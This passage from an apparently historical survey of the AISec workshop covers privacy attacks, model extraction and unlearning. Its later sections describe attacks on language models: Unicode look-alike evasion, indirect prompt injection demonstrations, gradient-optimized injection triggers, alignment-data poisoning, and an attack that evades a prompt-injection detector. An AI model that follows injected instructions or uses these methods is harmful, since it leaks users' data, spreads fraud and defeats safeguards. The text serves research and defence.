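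Randomness, which Carlini and Wagner had recommended, also led to a proof about classifiers rather than detectors. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter added random noise to many copies of an image, had the network label each copy, and chose the most common label. A small change to the image barely alters the collection of noisy copies, so if one label wins by a wide enough margin, no change within a calculable distance can overturn the result. For a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the method guaranteed a correct label for 49% of images against changes of up to 0.5, on the distance scale used above.

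*Getting a-Round Guarantees*, presented at the 2024 AISec by Jiankai Jin, Olga Ohrimenko and Benjamin Rubinstein (who had worked on the Berkeley group's poisoning studies), showed that rounding errors can invalidate the guarantees of certified classifiers. A certified classifier returns a label for an image and a radius within which no change to the image should alter that label. The proof behind this guarantee assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round. Suppose the nearest image with a different label is at a distance of 0.49999999, but rounding makes the program report a radius of 0.50000001. A few images within the reported radius then get a different label, and the paper describes an efficient way to search for them.

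In the easier of two settings, Jin and colleagues found violations of the guarantee in more than half of the cases they tried on random linear classifiers, up to 23% on a linear classifier for MNIST, and up to 15% on a neural network. When the rounding error is very small, an attacker gains almost nothing, because the label would have changed just outside the radius anyway. But some of the errors they exploited were much larger, and even a tiny violation makes the guarantee false as stated. They proposed calculating with intervals that are certain to contain the exact value, so that rounding can only make the reported radius smaller.

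## How did privacy become a main subject?

Differential privacy guarantees a limit on how much anyone can learn about one person's record from a model trained on that record. AISec's organizers listed the subject for years before the workshop received many papers on it.

### From a line in the call for papers to the first session

Early AISec papers on privacy mostly concerned what people disclose about themselves. The 2008 edition had the paper on location-sharing rules, and ACM (2009) mentions privacy on social networking sites among the next year's subjects. dblp's *6th AISec@CCS 2013* (2013) lists no privacy session and no paper on the privacy of training data. The closest was a paper on predicting how widely Facebook users would want to share a post. The next year's call for papers, AISec's *7th ACM Workshop on Artificial Intelligence and Security* (2014), listed 23 topics, two of which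 were differential privacy and privacy-preserving data mining.

The 2015 edition had a session called "Privacy, Learning and Security". It had three papers, according to dblp's *8th AISec@CCS 2015* (2015), and two of them were on differential privacy, both by Kendrick Boyd, Eric Lantz and David Page. In 2016 privacy was one of four themes, according to ACM (2016), with two more papers on differential privacy and two on re-identifying people in supposedly anonymous social networks. The 2017 edition had no privacy session, and its only work on differential privacy was a one-page abstract. ACM's *AISec Proceedings* (2018) lists no privacy session either, although Nicolas Papernot's keynote covered both the security and the privacy of machine learning.

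Privacy had its own session by 2015 but became a large and regular part of the workshop only in 2022. dblp's *12th AISec@CCS 2019* (2019) lists "Privacy-preserving Machine Learning" as the first session, with two papers. The session was missing from ACM's *AISEC'20 PROCEEDINGS* (2020), returned at the end of the 2021 programme with two papers, and has stayed since. A team that included Nathalie Baracaldo and Heiko Ludwig wrote three of the four papers from 2019 and 2021, so the session at first depended heavily on one group. ACM's *AISec'22* (2022) lists privacy first again, with five of the 14 papers, and the session no longer depended on one group. It had six of 21 papers in 2023 and four of 18 in 2024.

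The main privacy techniques came from outside AISec. Martín Abadi and colleagues presented a practical way to train neural networks with differential privacy at CCS in 2016. The next year, at another security conference, Reza Shokri and colleagues showed that commercial prediction services could reveal whether a record had been in the training data. Most of the AISec papers on privacy test, repair or extend these two results.

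### What differential privacy guarantees

Training usually involves some randomness, so the same data can produce slightly different models. Let M be a random training procedure, and let D and D′ be two datasets that are identical except that one contains an extra record. By the standard definition, which Annamalai (2024), in *It's Our Loss*, sets out, M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if every such pair and every set S of possible outputs satisfy

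Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

If ε and δ are both zero, the extra record has no effect on the probabilities. A larger ε lets the record affect them more. The second parameter, δ, is normally tiny and allows for rare outputs that break the limit set by ε.

The inequality applies to membership inference, in which an attacker inspects the finished model and decides whether a certain record was in the training data. Let S contain all the models for which the attacker answers "yes", and let D be the dataset with the record. The probability on the left is then the attack's true positive rate, and the one on the right is its false positive rate. With ε = 1, δ = 0 and a false positive rate of 1%, the true positive rate is at most 2.718 × 1%, or about 2.7%. An attacker who tests 1,000 members and 1,000 outsiders would be expected to identify at most 27 members correctly and to mistake ten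 outsiders for members.

Swapping the datasets and applying the inequality to the answer "no" shows that the true positive rate is also at most 1 − (1 − false positive rate)/e^ε. The table shows the smaller of the two limits for a false positive rate of 1% and a δ of zero.

| ε | Highest possible true positive rate |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1% |
| 1 | 2.7% |
| 3 | 20% |
| 5 | 99.3% |
| 8 | 99.97% |

At ε = 5 or more, the guarantee allows an almost perfect attack. That doesn't mean anyone can carry one out.

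### Clipping and noise

The usual way to train a neural network under this guarantee is differentially private stochastic gradient descent, or DP-SGD. An ordinary training step takes a small random batch of examples and computes a gradient for each one, which shows how to change the weights to reduce the error on that example. It then adds up the gradients and adjusts the weights accordingly. DP-SGD changes this step in two ways.

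1. It clips each example's gradient. If the gradient is longer than a limit C, the algorithm shrinks it to length C and keeps its direction. With C = 1, the gradient (3, 4), which has length 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8).
2. It adds random noise to the sum of the clipped gradients. The noise in each coordinate has a standard deviation of σ × C, where the trainer chooses σ.

Clipping ensures that no record, however unusual, can move the sum by more than C, so the trainer knows how much noise will hide it. Each step still leaks a little information, and the leaks add up. If 10,000 steps each have ε = 0.01, simple addition gives a total ε of 100, which is useless as a guarantee. The advanced composition theorem, which Annamalai quotes, gives about 5.3 for the same steps if δ rises by 0.00001. Later accounting methods give even tighter totals and are a large part of why DP-SGD became practical.

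The noise reduces accuracy most in large networks, because every weight receives some. In *Equivariant Differentially Private Deep Learning* (2023), Florian Hölzl, Daniel Rueckert and Georgios Kaissis therefore used networks that need fewer weights. The design of these networks already accounts for symmetries such as rotation, so they do not have to learn each orientation of a shape separately. On the CIFAR-10 photographs, accuracy rose by up to 9% compared with the best earlier results, and computing time fell by more than 85%.

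### What models reveal without it

Models tend to assign higher confidence to examples they trained on, so the simplest membership inference attack checks for unusually high confidence. A model's owner might respond by publishing only the predicted label. At AISec 2021, Shadi Rahimian, Tribhuvanesh Orekondy and Mario Fritz presented a sampling attack that needs only that label. The attacker queries many slightly altered copies of a record and observes how often the label changes.

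In 2022 Conti, Li and colleagues tested an attack that uses only a graph neural network's predicted labels to infer whether a node was in its training data. These models classify the nodes of a graph, such as patients or social media users, using information about each node and its neighbours. An attacker can ask for a node's label with or without the neighbours' information and compare the answers. On most datasets and models the attack was right about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing when half the nodes were in the training data. None of the four defences they tried, including dropout, stopped it completely.

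An average accuracy of 60% can mean that a membership inference attack is slightly better than guessing on everyone, or that it is nearly certain about a few people and useless on the rest, which is worse for those few. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues made this argument in 2022 and recommended reporting the true positive rate at a very low false positive rate, the same two rates that differential privacy limits.

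Regular retraining, which malware detectors need because of concept drift, can also leak information about the training data. In *Information Leakage from Data Updates in Machine Learning Models* (2023), Tian Hui, Farhad Farokhi and Olga Ohrimenko considered an attacker who has versions of a model from before and after a change to its training data. Suppose a hospital corrects one patient's diagnosis and retrains its model. The attacker queries both versions about that patient and uses the difference in their confidence to guess the new diagnosis. The team tested logistic regression and a small neural network on two public datasets, and found that having both versions could reveal more than having only the new one. People with rare values were easier to attack. So were groups of records that had all changed in the same way, because repeated changes alter the model more.

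Researchers also use membership inference to audit models, and someone might want to use it as evidence that a company trained on their data. Kong, Roy Chowdhury and Chaudhuri cast doubt on this use in *Forgeability and Membership Inference Attacks* (2022). Each training step depends on the sum or average of many gradients, so different batches of data can change the weights in almost the same way. The model's owner can look for substitute batches that omit the disputed record and present them as the training history. Kong and colleagues call the result a proof of repudiation, and found that owners could construct one efficiently. Even if the attack is correct, its output cannot prove that the owner trained on the record. The owner's denial doesn't improve the person's privacy either, since the model reveals just as much as before.

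Some defences reduce leakage without a formal guarantee. RepKD, by Mazzone, van den Heuvel and colleagues, trains a second model on the first one's blurred answers to a different set of data, then a third on the second's, and so on. In their tests it made a black-box attack completely ineffective and weakened a white-box one, while reducing accuracy by 0.6%. That is a much better trade-off between privacy and accuracy than DP-SGD usually offers, but it holds only for the attacks the team tried.

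### How much noise is enough?

The definition of differential privacy gives no guidance on how to choose its parameter, ε. *Probing the Transition to Dataset-Level Privacy in ML Models* (2023), by Tyler LeBlond and colleagues, describes this as a weakness and responds with a "privacy profile", which ranks individual training records by how exposed they are. The profile also helps show how small ε must be before models trained with and without a record become hard to tell apart.

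People who choose ε for the worst case want a guarantee that covers every record, dataset and attacker, including attackers who use methods not yet invented. The failures of the ten detectors that Carlini and Wagner tested are a good argument for such a guarantee. A privacy defence that survives today's attacks may fail next year, when the model and the secrets in it are already public.

Giovanni Cherubin, an AISec keynote speaker, and colleagues prefer to start with particular threats. In *Closed-Form Bounds for DP-SGD against Record-level Inference* (2024), they point out that ε must be small to give a meaningful limit on an attack, and that the noise this requires can ruin the model. They instead calculate limits on membership inference and attribute inference (guessing an unknown value in a record) directly from the training settings.

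How much protection a given ε provides depends heavily on the threat. At ε = 8, as the table shows, differential privacy hardly limits membership inference. But if an attacker wants to recover a random nine-digit number that appears in a single record, a blind guess succeeds once in a billion times, and the same guarantee keeps the attacker's chance below e^8 (about 2,981) in a billion, or 0.0003%. A clinic whose patient list is secret could not accept ε = 8, while a company with a public customer list perhaps could. The weakness of this approach is that someone has to think of every important threat beforehand.

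Part of the dispute is technical. The standard analysis of DP-SGD assumes that the attacker sees the model after every training step, but companies release only the last one. Several teams had audited DP-SGD by attacking models trained with and without a chosen record. When they had access to only the final model, they mostly measured less leakage than the theory allows. Researchers had already proved that hiding the earlier models improves the guarantee for some simple loss functions (the measure of error that training reduces). If this were true for every loss function, trainers could add less noise and claim the same ε.

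Annamalai proved that it is not, with a counterexample. In the simplified setting of the proof, the noisy sum at each step is drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ, centred on 0 if the record is absent. If the record is present, it enters the batch with probability q, and the centre moves to 1 when it does. An attacker who sees every step can score each sum by the logarithm of the ratio between its likelihood with the record and its likelihood without it. With σ = 1 and q = 0.5, a sum of 1.5 scores +0.62 and a sum of −0.5 scores −0.38. Adding up the scores gives the best possible test of whether the record is present.

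Annamalai designed a loss function that makes training calculate these scores and store their running total in the weights. The final model therefore contains everything the attacker could have learned from all the earlier ones, and an audit found leakage that exactly matched the theoretical limit. Nobody would choose this loss function to train a useful model. The counterexample rules out a better general guarantee, but an ordinary network may still leak much less.

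*Tighter Privacy Auditing of DP-SGD in the Hidden State Threat Model* (2024) concludes that hiding the intermediate steps gives no extra protection when batches are large relative to the noise, but may help when they are small enough. Even then, a record's privacy loss levels off above zero as training continues, whereas with convex loss functions (bowl-shaped ones with no separate dips) it gradually disappears. Anyone who wants to use less noise than the worst case requires must therefore rely on a more specific assumption, such as one about the batch size, the type of loss or the attacker's goal, and should state it along with ε.

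### Learning without collecting the data

Both papers in the 2019 session were about federated learning, in which participants such as hospitals or phones each train a shared model on their own data and send a server only the resulting changes to the weights. The server combines the changes and sends back a new model.

Those changes can still reveal the data. An ordinary classifier's last layer has one adjustable number, called a bias, for each class. The gradient for that number is the average probability the model assigns to the class minus the share of examples in that class. Suppose an untrained model assigns each of three classes a probability of 0.333, and a hospital's update contains the bias gradients −0.267, 0.233 and 0.033. Subtracting each gradient from 0.333 shows that 60% of the hospital's patients are in the first class, 10% in the second and 30% in the third.

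Ramakrishna and Dán worked out when a server can recover such proportions exactly and proposed four methods for estimating them in other cases. Their methods did significantly better than existing ones on four datasets. *Harmful Bias* (2024) presented a general attack that recovers labels from the bias gradients.

One defence is for each participant to add noise, but the total can be far more than necessary. If 100 participants each add enough to protect themselves alone, the standard deviation of the combined noise is ten times what a single trusted trainer would need. Stacey Truex and colleagues, in *A Hybrid Approach to Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning* (2019), combined differential privacy with cryptography that lets the server see only the sum, so each of the 100 participants could add a tenth as much noise. Participants who collude can subtract their own noise, so the system has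 to allow for some dishonest ones.

The cryptography also takes time, because many such protocols require several rounds of messages between the participants and the server. PROV-FL, by Dasu, Sarkar and Mandal, needs only one round. It also lets the server verify that the combined model is authentic, and allows participants to join or leave during training.

### Copying the model itself

Model extraction, or copying a model by querying it, threatens the model's owner more than the people in its training data. *Efficient Model Extraction via Boundary Sampling* (Biton Dor and Mirsky, 2024) presented a new extraction attack and won the workshop's best paper award that year. The attack is "data-free", meaning that the attacker starts without any examples like those used to train the target model.

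Earlier black-box methods queried the victim model with huge numbers of inputs that it already classified with high confidence. Biton Dor and Mirsky instead used an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly varies its best candidates, to find inputs near the boundary between classes, where the model's confidence is low. For example, suppose a model with one input feature answers "yes" above some threshold between 0 and 1. After 20 random queries, the attacker typically knows the threshold to within about a tenth. If each query instead falls in the middle of the remaining interval, 20 queries locate it to within a millionth. Real models have boundaries in thousands of dimensions, so the saving is much less clear-cut, but queries far from any boundary still reveal little.

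*Beyond Labeling Oracles* (Shafran et al., 2024) found that many model-stealing attacks implicitly assume the attacker can draw examples from the victim's own data distribution, and that this access affects success more than any strategy for choosing queries. Someone with plenty of suitable data could label it and train a model without stealing anything. A data-free attack avoids that objection, at least in principle.

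Other researchers have tried to recover a network's exact weights, which is harder than copying its behaviour. An attacker who sees only the network's output labels has to follow the decision boundary and detect the bends where a neuron (one of the network's units) switches on or off. *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (2026) explains that this is difficult in practice because errors in measuring the boundary's direction can look like bends, and the attacker does not know how far away the next real bend is. One earlier demonstration on a trained network used access to its internals, and another used an artificial network designed to make the task easier. The 2026 paper proposes a way to determine which side of each bend a neuron is active on without making extra queries for that purpose.

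AISec papers have also proposed defences. In 2021, Zhanyuan Zhang, Yizheng Chen and David Wagner presented SEAT, which looks for the suspiciously similar queries that extraction tends to involve. Schlögl and Böhme's 2020 system, eNNclave, is designed for models that run on a customer's own device. It keeps all the secret weights in the last layers and runs only those layers in a protected part of the processor, so the other layers can run at full speed on ordinary hardware.

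An attacker may be able to learn about a model without querying it. *Music to My Ears* (2024) used a small microphone to record graphics processors while they ran neural networks, and extracted information about the networks from the recordings.

### Removing a record after training

European law often gives people the right to have a company delete their data. Deleting a row from a database does not remove its influence on a model already trained on it. Machine unlearning aims to remove that influence without retraining the model from scratch.

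One exact method is to divide the data into parts, or shards, and train a separate model on each. With a million records in 20 equal shards, removing one record means retraining one model on fewer than 50,000 records, but each model learns from less data. Troiani, Susilo and colleagues adapted sharding to federated learning at the 2025 AISec, arranging the shards in a tree. Approximate methods instead adjust the existing weights, which can damage what the model learned from everyone else's data. Dine, Furon and Faure tried to limit this damage by selecting which weights to change, using a statistical test that allows for noise in the gradients.

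Forged training histories make approximate unlearning hard to verify. If a model's owner can produce a history that omits a record but leads to the same weights, the owner can claim to have unlearned the record while leaving the model unchanged. Kong and colleagues built their work on this observation. An auditor has to check how the owner removed the data, because the weights alone cannot show whether the owner did so. Unlearning may also expose the person who asked for it, since anyone who kept the old model can compare it with the new one.

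Unlearning and membership inference both remained unsettled for large language models in 2026, and AISec's call for papers that year still listed the extraction of sensitive data from trained models as a problem. Michael Duan and colleagues found in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) that existing attacks on models of up to 12 billion weights mostly did little better than guessing. One reason is that these models train on enormous collections of text and go through them only about once. Some attacks had appeared to succeed because they could detect that the texts outside the training data were newer.

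In 2025, Jamie Hayes and colleagues tried a stronger attack, which requires training many comparison models, on models of up to a billion weights. It did better than guessing, but only modestly better under realistic training conditions. This result is only partly reassuring, because language models can repeat some of their training text word for word even when the average text is safe.

To make a model unlearn a text, a company first needs to know what the model should forget, and it may have only a partial or reworded copy. In a paper at AISec 2025, Wang, Zhang and colleagues found that existing unlearning methods still worked well with such copies as long as they kept the main meaning. But Shengyuan Hu and colleagues had shown in 2024 that a little further training on loosely related text could bring back knowledge that a model had supposedly lost.

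A. Feder Cooper, Katherine Lee and colleagues raised a more basic objection in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024). A language model can combine facts from many sources, so it may still produce the unwanted information after every document containing it has been removed. A company that has to prevent a particular output will usually need to filter what the model produces as well. Lee gave a keynote on unlearning at the 2025 workshop.

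## How did attacks on language models reach the workshop?

AISec's earliest papers on fooling programs that process text were about spam filters, which attackers evaded by adding words. In *Unicode Evil*, Dionysiou and Athanasopoulos (2021) changed how words were encoded while keeping them the same to a reader's eye. Unicode, the standard that gives a number to each character in the world's writing systems, contains many characters that look alike. For example, the Latin "a" and the Cyrillic "а" have different numbers, so a program treats them as different letters.

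Dionysiou and Athanasopoulos trained two neural networks on handwritten letters and used them to find the Unicode characters that most resemble each letter of the English alphabet. Their program, EvilText, substituted these characters for either every letter of a text or only the letters in opinion words, which it identified using a published list. Many classifiers of the time converted every unfamiliar word to the same placeholder, so an altered "terrible" gave them no information. The attacker did not need to query the classifier. EvilText altered more than 10,000 short film reviews in about two seconds.

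When EvilText replaced every letter, it fooled a logistic regression model on 100% of negative reviews and 0% of positive ones, on all three datasets. The paper treats the second figure as a sign of robustness. A simpler explanation is that the model could no longer recognise the words in any review and labelled them all positive. Filters for toxic comments showed a similar pattern. The attack got 99.7% of toxic comments past one neural network, but made it flag only 0.25% of harmless ones. With FastText, a classifier that also analyses parts of words, it got 21% of toxic comments through and caused 77% of harmless ones to be flagged. Replacing every letter therefore works best when the classifier's default label is the one the attacker wants.

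All 51 participants in a survey could read the altered texts, and 91.5% of their answers rated the task easy or very easy. A commercial spelling checker did not stop the versions that used look-alike characters. Converting those characters back to English letters probably would, but it would also damage text in languages that need them.

*Text Processing Like Humans Do* (2019) had already swapped in look-alike characters, so the idea was not entirely new. In *Bad Characters*, published the same year as *Unicode Evil*, Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues (2021) studied changes to text that readers cannot notice. Dionysiou and Athanasopoulos left tests on transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, to later work.

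### Instructions and data in one stream

An attacker who takes control of a language model can make it do anything the surrounding application allows, such as searching the web or sending email, whereas evading a classifier only changes the label it assigns.

A language model predicts which text comes next, and chatbots are further trained to follow instructions. When a user asks an assistant to summarize a web page, the application combines the developer's instructions, the user's request and the text of the page into one input. The model receives this input as a single sequence of tokens (words or parts of words) and calculates each new token from everything before it. Applications usually put markers between the parts, but the markers are tokens too. The model has learned from examples to treat the text after them differently, but its design doesn't force it to.

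Database software had a similar problem, which programmers can avoid by sending the command and the data separately, so that the database never runs data as a command. Ordinary language models don't separate the two. Training a model to ignore every instruction in a document would not work, because many legitimate tasks depend on those instructions. For instance, a user might ask an assistant to carry out the to-do list in a colleague's email. Whether a sentence is a command depends on its meaning and context, and the model can misjudge both.

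Users had already found that they could override a chatbot's instructions by typing new ones. Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, studied attackers who never talk to the chatbot but put instructions in material that it will later read for a user, who becomes the victim. They called this indirect prompt injection. The team posted a first version in February 2023, three months after the release of ChatGPT, and presented the paper at AISec that November. The reviewers chose it as the year's best paper, according to AISec's *16th ACM Workshop on Artificial Intelligence and Security* (2023).

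An attacker can plant such text on a public web page or in a code library and wait for a model to retrieve it, or send it directly in an email. The attacker can also trick users into pasting it into the chat. The visible part can be very short, because it may only tell the model to fetch longer instructions from elsewhere.

### Six threats

Greshake and colleagues classified attacks by the harm they do instead of by technique, so that the list would still apply when techniques changed. The table gives their six categories, with one or two of the demonstrations for each. Bing Chat was Microsoft's search assistant and ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. The mock assistants were applications the team built for the demonstrations.

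| Threat | Attacker's aim | Demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | Obtain private data | Bing Chat drew out the name of a tester playing a journalist, then offered a link with the name hidden in it |
| Fraud | Obtain money or passwords | Bing Chat told the tester to verify an account to claim a gift card |
| Malware | Spread harmful software or the injected text itself | A mock email assistant forwarded the injection to the user's contacts |
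| Intrusion | Gain lasting control | One mock assistant fetched new orders from the attacker's server; another stored the injection in its memory and followed it again in a later session |
| Manipulated content | Distort what the user learns | Bing Chat gave false summaries and dismissed a newspaper as unreliable |
| Availability | Make the system slow or useless | Bing Chat worked on a hidden task until it timed out |

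In the journalist example, the injected text stated the goal and told the model to avoid suspicion, but suggested no method. Bing Chat produced the small talk and flattery on its own. An attacker therefore needs much less skill than in earlier attacks on machine learning, which usually involved calculating a change to the input. Bing Chat ended the conversation when a user typed a known jailbreak, but followed similar text from a web page. Microsoft seems to have filtered what users typed and what the model answered, without considering what it retrieved.

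### What the demonstrations proved

The mock assistants ran on GPT-4 or an older OpenAI model and could search, open web addresses, read and send email, look up contacts and store notes. The team prepared all the content in advance, so the assistants used no real websites or mailboxes. For Bing Chat, the team used a browser sidebar that let the model read the page on screen, and hid the injections in files on their own computer to avoid putting harmful text on the public web. The team also tested GitHub Copilot, which suggests code to programmers. Injections in an imported package could influence its suggestions, but worked much less well inside larger programs. The team had no access to ChatGPT's plugins or to Microsoft's assistant for office software.

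The paper reports no success rates. Its evidence is example prompts and screenshots from individual sessions, which might not be repeatable because Microsoft could change Bing Chat at any time. Greshake and colleagues explain that success is hard to measure in a long conversation because it depends on what the user asks and whether the deception remains convincing. Some of the model's false statements were too blatant to fool many people, and the team ran no study with real users.

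This evidence establishes that a vulnerability exists, since one working example is enough for that. It also suggests that the attacks were easy, because many of the prompts worked on the first attempt, even with spelling mistakes. It cannot show how often an attack would succeed, which systems were safest or how much harm to expect.

The paper could not recommend a reliable defence. One option was to remove instructions from retrieved text before the model read it, but a filter capable of recognizing a disguised instruction might follow it. A simpler filter would not follow instructions, but it could miss those in an unusual encoding. Another option was to have a second model check for signs of attack without reading the retrieved text. It might catch a scam, but it could not recognize a false summary without reading the original.

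### From a paper to official guidance

Security organizations soon adopted the term. In January 2024 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning whose section on indirect prompt injection drew on the paper's examples. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software weaknesses, ranks prompt injection as the top threat to applications built on language models. That ranking is weaker evidence of the paper's influence, because it also covers direct injection, which people already knew about.

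Researchers still use the 2023 paper as a starting point. *The Devil is in the Context* (November 2026), which describes nine dimensions of prompt injection, cites it alongside recent work on attacks through an agent's memory and on agents that operate a computer. An agent is a system in which a language model plans and takes actions, often with little supervision. Greshake and colleagues had named such systems as the next thing to study.

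### Searching for better injections

Greshake and colleagues wrote their injections by hand. *Neural Exec* (Pasquini, Strohmeier and Troncoso, 2024) used a program to find them, much as earlier researchers had calculated adversarial images. The paper divides an injection into a payload, which is the instruction the attacker wants the model to carry out, and a trigger, which is the surrounding text that makes the model treat the payload as a command.

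A perfect trigger would make the model respond as though it had received only the payload. The program therefore scored each candidate by the probability that the model would give that response. It averaged this probability over many payloads, tasks and surrounding texts because the attacker does not know what the user will ask. A token can't be changed slightly, as a pixel can, so the program used the gradient to choose promising token swaps, tested some of them and kept the best. It usually repeated this for 150 to 250 rounds.

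The team tested the new triggers on four open models, using 100 combinations of task and payload that were not used in the search. On average, the models carried out the payload in 91% of tests. On every model, the new triggers worked at least twice as often as the best of 12 hand-written ones. Another language model judged whether each attack had succeeded, and it counted cases in which the target model did both the attacker's task and the user's as successes.

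Real applications often cut a document into chunks and give the model only those closest in meaning to the user's question, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. This can split an injection in two or leave it out altogether. Pasquini and colleagues designed their triggers to survive the process, and with chunks of 500 characters about 80% arrived complete. The 91% figure assumes that the injection has already reached the model. If the two rates were independent, about 73% of attacks would succeed overall.

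The search requires the model's weights, so the method applies most directly to open models. But the team also wrote a trigger by hand that imitated patterns in the computed ones. It worked on a version of GPT-4, whose weights they did not have, about five times as often as earlier hand-written triggers.

These results are evidence against defences that search for known attack phrases. Two triggers produced by the same procedure from different random starting points worked equally well on the same model but shared only 5% of their tokens. Pasquini and colleagues advised developers to remove from outside text anything that resembles the markers separating instructions from data, including rough imitations. For future models, they recommended markers that ordinary text cannot reproduce.

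### Five tokens that resist injection

A company that trains a model can teach it to ignore injected instructions, but the change affects every customer, including those who never process untrusted text. A developer who uses the model can add a written warning to the input, which is easy to remove but gives little protection. In *Defending Against Prompt Injection With a Few DefensiveTokens*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried to combine the stronger protection of training with the flexibility of a warning. The team included Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, who had broken the ten detectors in 2017.

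A language model first converts each token into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it. In the models in this study, each embedding has about 4,000 numbers. Chen and colleagues added five new tokens that correspond to no word and calculated embeddings for them without changing the model itself.

1. They started with five random embeddings, about 20,000 numbers in total, and a public collection of 51,000 example tasks.
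2. They recorded the undefended model's answer to each task.
3. They left half of the tasks unchanged and inserted an injected instruction into the other half.
4. They put the five tokens in front of each task and adjusted their embeddings to make the recorded answer as likely as possible, whether or not the task contained an injection.

This took an hour on four graphics processors. A developer who handles untrusted text puts the five tokens at the start of the input. The model is unchanged for anyone who leaves them out.

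The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded, averaged over four open models with 7 or 8 billion weights. The "reminder" is a sentence telling the model to ignore instructions in the data. The "sandwich" repeats the user's request after the data. The last row is for StruQ, a training method that changes all the model's weights.

| Defence | Hand-written attacks, 208 tasks | Optimized attack, same tasks | Hand-written attacks, 31,000 tasks | Attacks on tool use |
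|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 95% | 27% | 27% |
| Reminder | 59% | 98% | 27% | 33% |
| Sandwich | 68% | 100% | 11% | 13% |
| DefensiveTokens | 1.7% | 49% | 0.24% | 5.2% |
| Retraining the model | 0% | 29% | 0.20% | 0.6% |

Written warnings did little, and on tool use the reminder did worse than no defence. The new tokens may have worked better because the numbers in their embeddings were much larger. In one model, these were on average more than a hundred times as large as those for real words, so no written sentence could have had the same effect. The tokens barely affected the quality of ordinary answers. When another language model was used to compare answers, the four models beat a version of GPT-4 about 30% of the time, with or without the tokens.

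The second column matters most for security. The attacker in that test knew the embeddings of the defensive tokens and used the gradient to get past them, as Carlini and Wagner had recommended in 2017. Nearly half of the attacks succeeded, with rates ranging from 25% on one version of Llama to 74% on Qwen. The defence makes injection harder for an attacker who has the model's weights, but far from impossible, and retraining the model did only somewhat better. Chen and colleagues point out that the tokens do not protect against jailbreaks.

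AISec selected this paper for one of its four spotlight talks in 2025. Another paper that year, *Enhancing Prompt Injection Attacks to LLMs via Poisoning Alignment*, studied how training can have the opposite effect. Alignment is the further training that teaches a model to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests, often with examples from outside the company that trains it. Zedian Shao and colleagues added examples in which the answer marked as correct follows an injected instruction. Even a small share of these examples made models much more vulnerable to later injections. The models' scores on standard tests of ability hardly changed, so a company that checked only those scores would not notice the poisoning.

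### Detection, and limits on what an agent can do

Other defences try to detect an injection before the model acts on it. One method gives a model the suspicious text and an instruction to repeat a secret word. If the model fails to repeat the word, something in the text has probably overridden the instruction. Papers had reported almost perfect results for this test. In *How Not to Detect Prompt Injections with an LLM* (2025), Sarthak Choudhary and colleagues designed an attack specifically to evade it. The attack almost always passed the test and usually still took effect afterwards. Like many detectors for adversarial images, this one had worked well only against attackers who did not know about it.

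The position had not changed much by November 2026. In the abstract of his keynote for that month's AISec workshop, Boris Köpf of Microsoft wrote that most defences for agents either work only with some probability or depend on people to approve important actions. The first kind gives no firm assurance, and the second makes the agent less useful because it is meant to work without supervision.

Köpf's alternative is information-flow control, an older idea from computer security. The system labels each piece of data by how confidential and how trustworthy it is, and anything the agent derives from that data inherits the labels. Fixed rules that the language model cannot change then determine what the agent may do. Suppose an agent reads an email from a stranger with instructions to send a contract to an outside address. The address came from an untrusted source and the contract is confidential,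 so the rules block the message even if the model tries to follow the injected instructions.

Such rules limit the damage from an injection but do not prevent it. They cannot stop a stranger's email from distorting a summary of it, because the summary is supposed to depend on the email. Chen and colleagues noted in 2025 that system-level defences of this type stop only some injections and make the system noticeably less useful. Many published defences had failed against adaptive attackers in 2025, so a developer in late 2026 still had good reason to assume that some injections would succeed and to restrict what the agent could do afterwards.

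### Jailbreaks that change over time

In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and wants the model to produce something it was trained to refuse. Piet, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *JailbreaksOverTime* that jailbreak detectors suffer from concept drift, as malware detectors do.

They assembled 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests, all dated between February and December 2023. Many of the jailbreaks came from a website where users shared them and voted on which ones worked. For each day, the team drew jailbreaks at random in proportion to their votes, to imitate how successful ones spread. The collection covers only general-purpose jailbreaks, which a user can combine with any harmful request.

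A detector trained on the first month missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. Piet and colleagues retrained a detector every week on its own classifications, without new human labels. This reduced the share of missed jailbreaks over the whole period from 4% to 0.3%, with the threshold set to flag 0.1% of harmless requests. The method worked as well as retraining on correct labels for every earlier request.

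This risky kind of retraining worked here because new jailbreaks mostly resembled older ones. The detector recognized them and learned their new features before they had changed much. It would not recognize a completely new type, so it could not learn from it in this way.

For such cases the team built a second system, which needs no training and tests what a suspicious text does. It separates the possible jailbreak from the harmful request, attaches the jailbreak to other harmful questions that the model normally refuses, and checks whether the model now answers them. The table compares the methods when each flags 1% of harmless requests. PromptGuard is an existing detector.

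| Method | Jailbreaks missed |
|---|---|
| PromptGuard | 13.1% |
| Active monitoring (the second system) | 4.1% |
| Baseline detector | 2.0% |
| Weekly retraining on its own labels | 0.2% |

Active monitoring missed more jailbreaks overall, but it caught some computer-generated ones unlike anything in the training data. Piet and colleagues suggest using it to alert human analysts.

The study assumes that attackers do not know about the detector or do not adapt to it. That is a serious limitation for a system that trains on its own labels, because someone could try a version of the Berkeley group's "Boiling Frog" attack, with requests that become slightly more suspicious each week. The data are also from 2023, and jailbreaks against newer models may change faster or be spread over several messages, a type the study left out.

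Any such study needs a definition of success. In *Rethinking How to Evaluate Language Model Jailbreak* (2025), Hongyu Cai and colleagues objected that the usual tests give a single yes or no, and that it is often unclear what they are meant to measure. They proposed measuring separately whether the response violates the model's safeguards, how informative it is, and how truthful it is in relation to the request.

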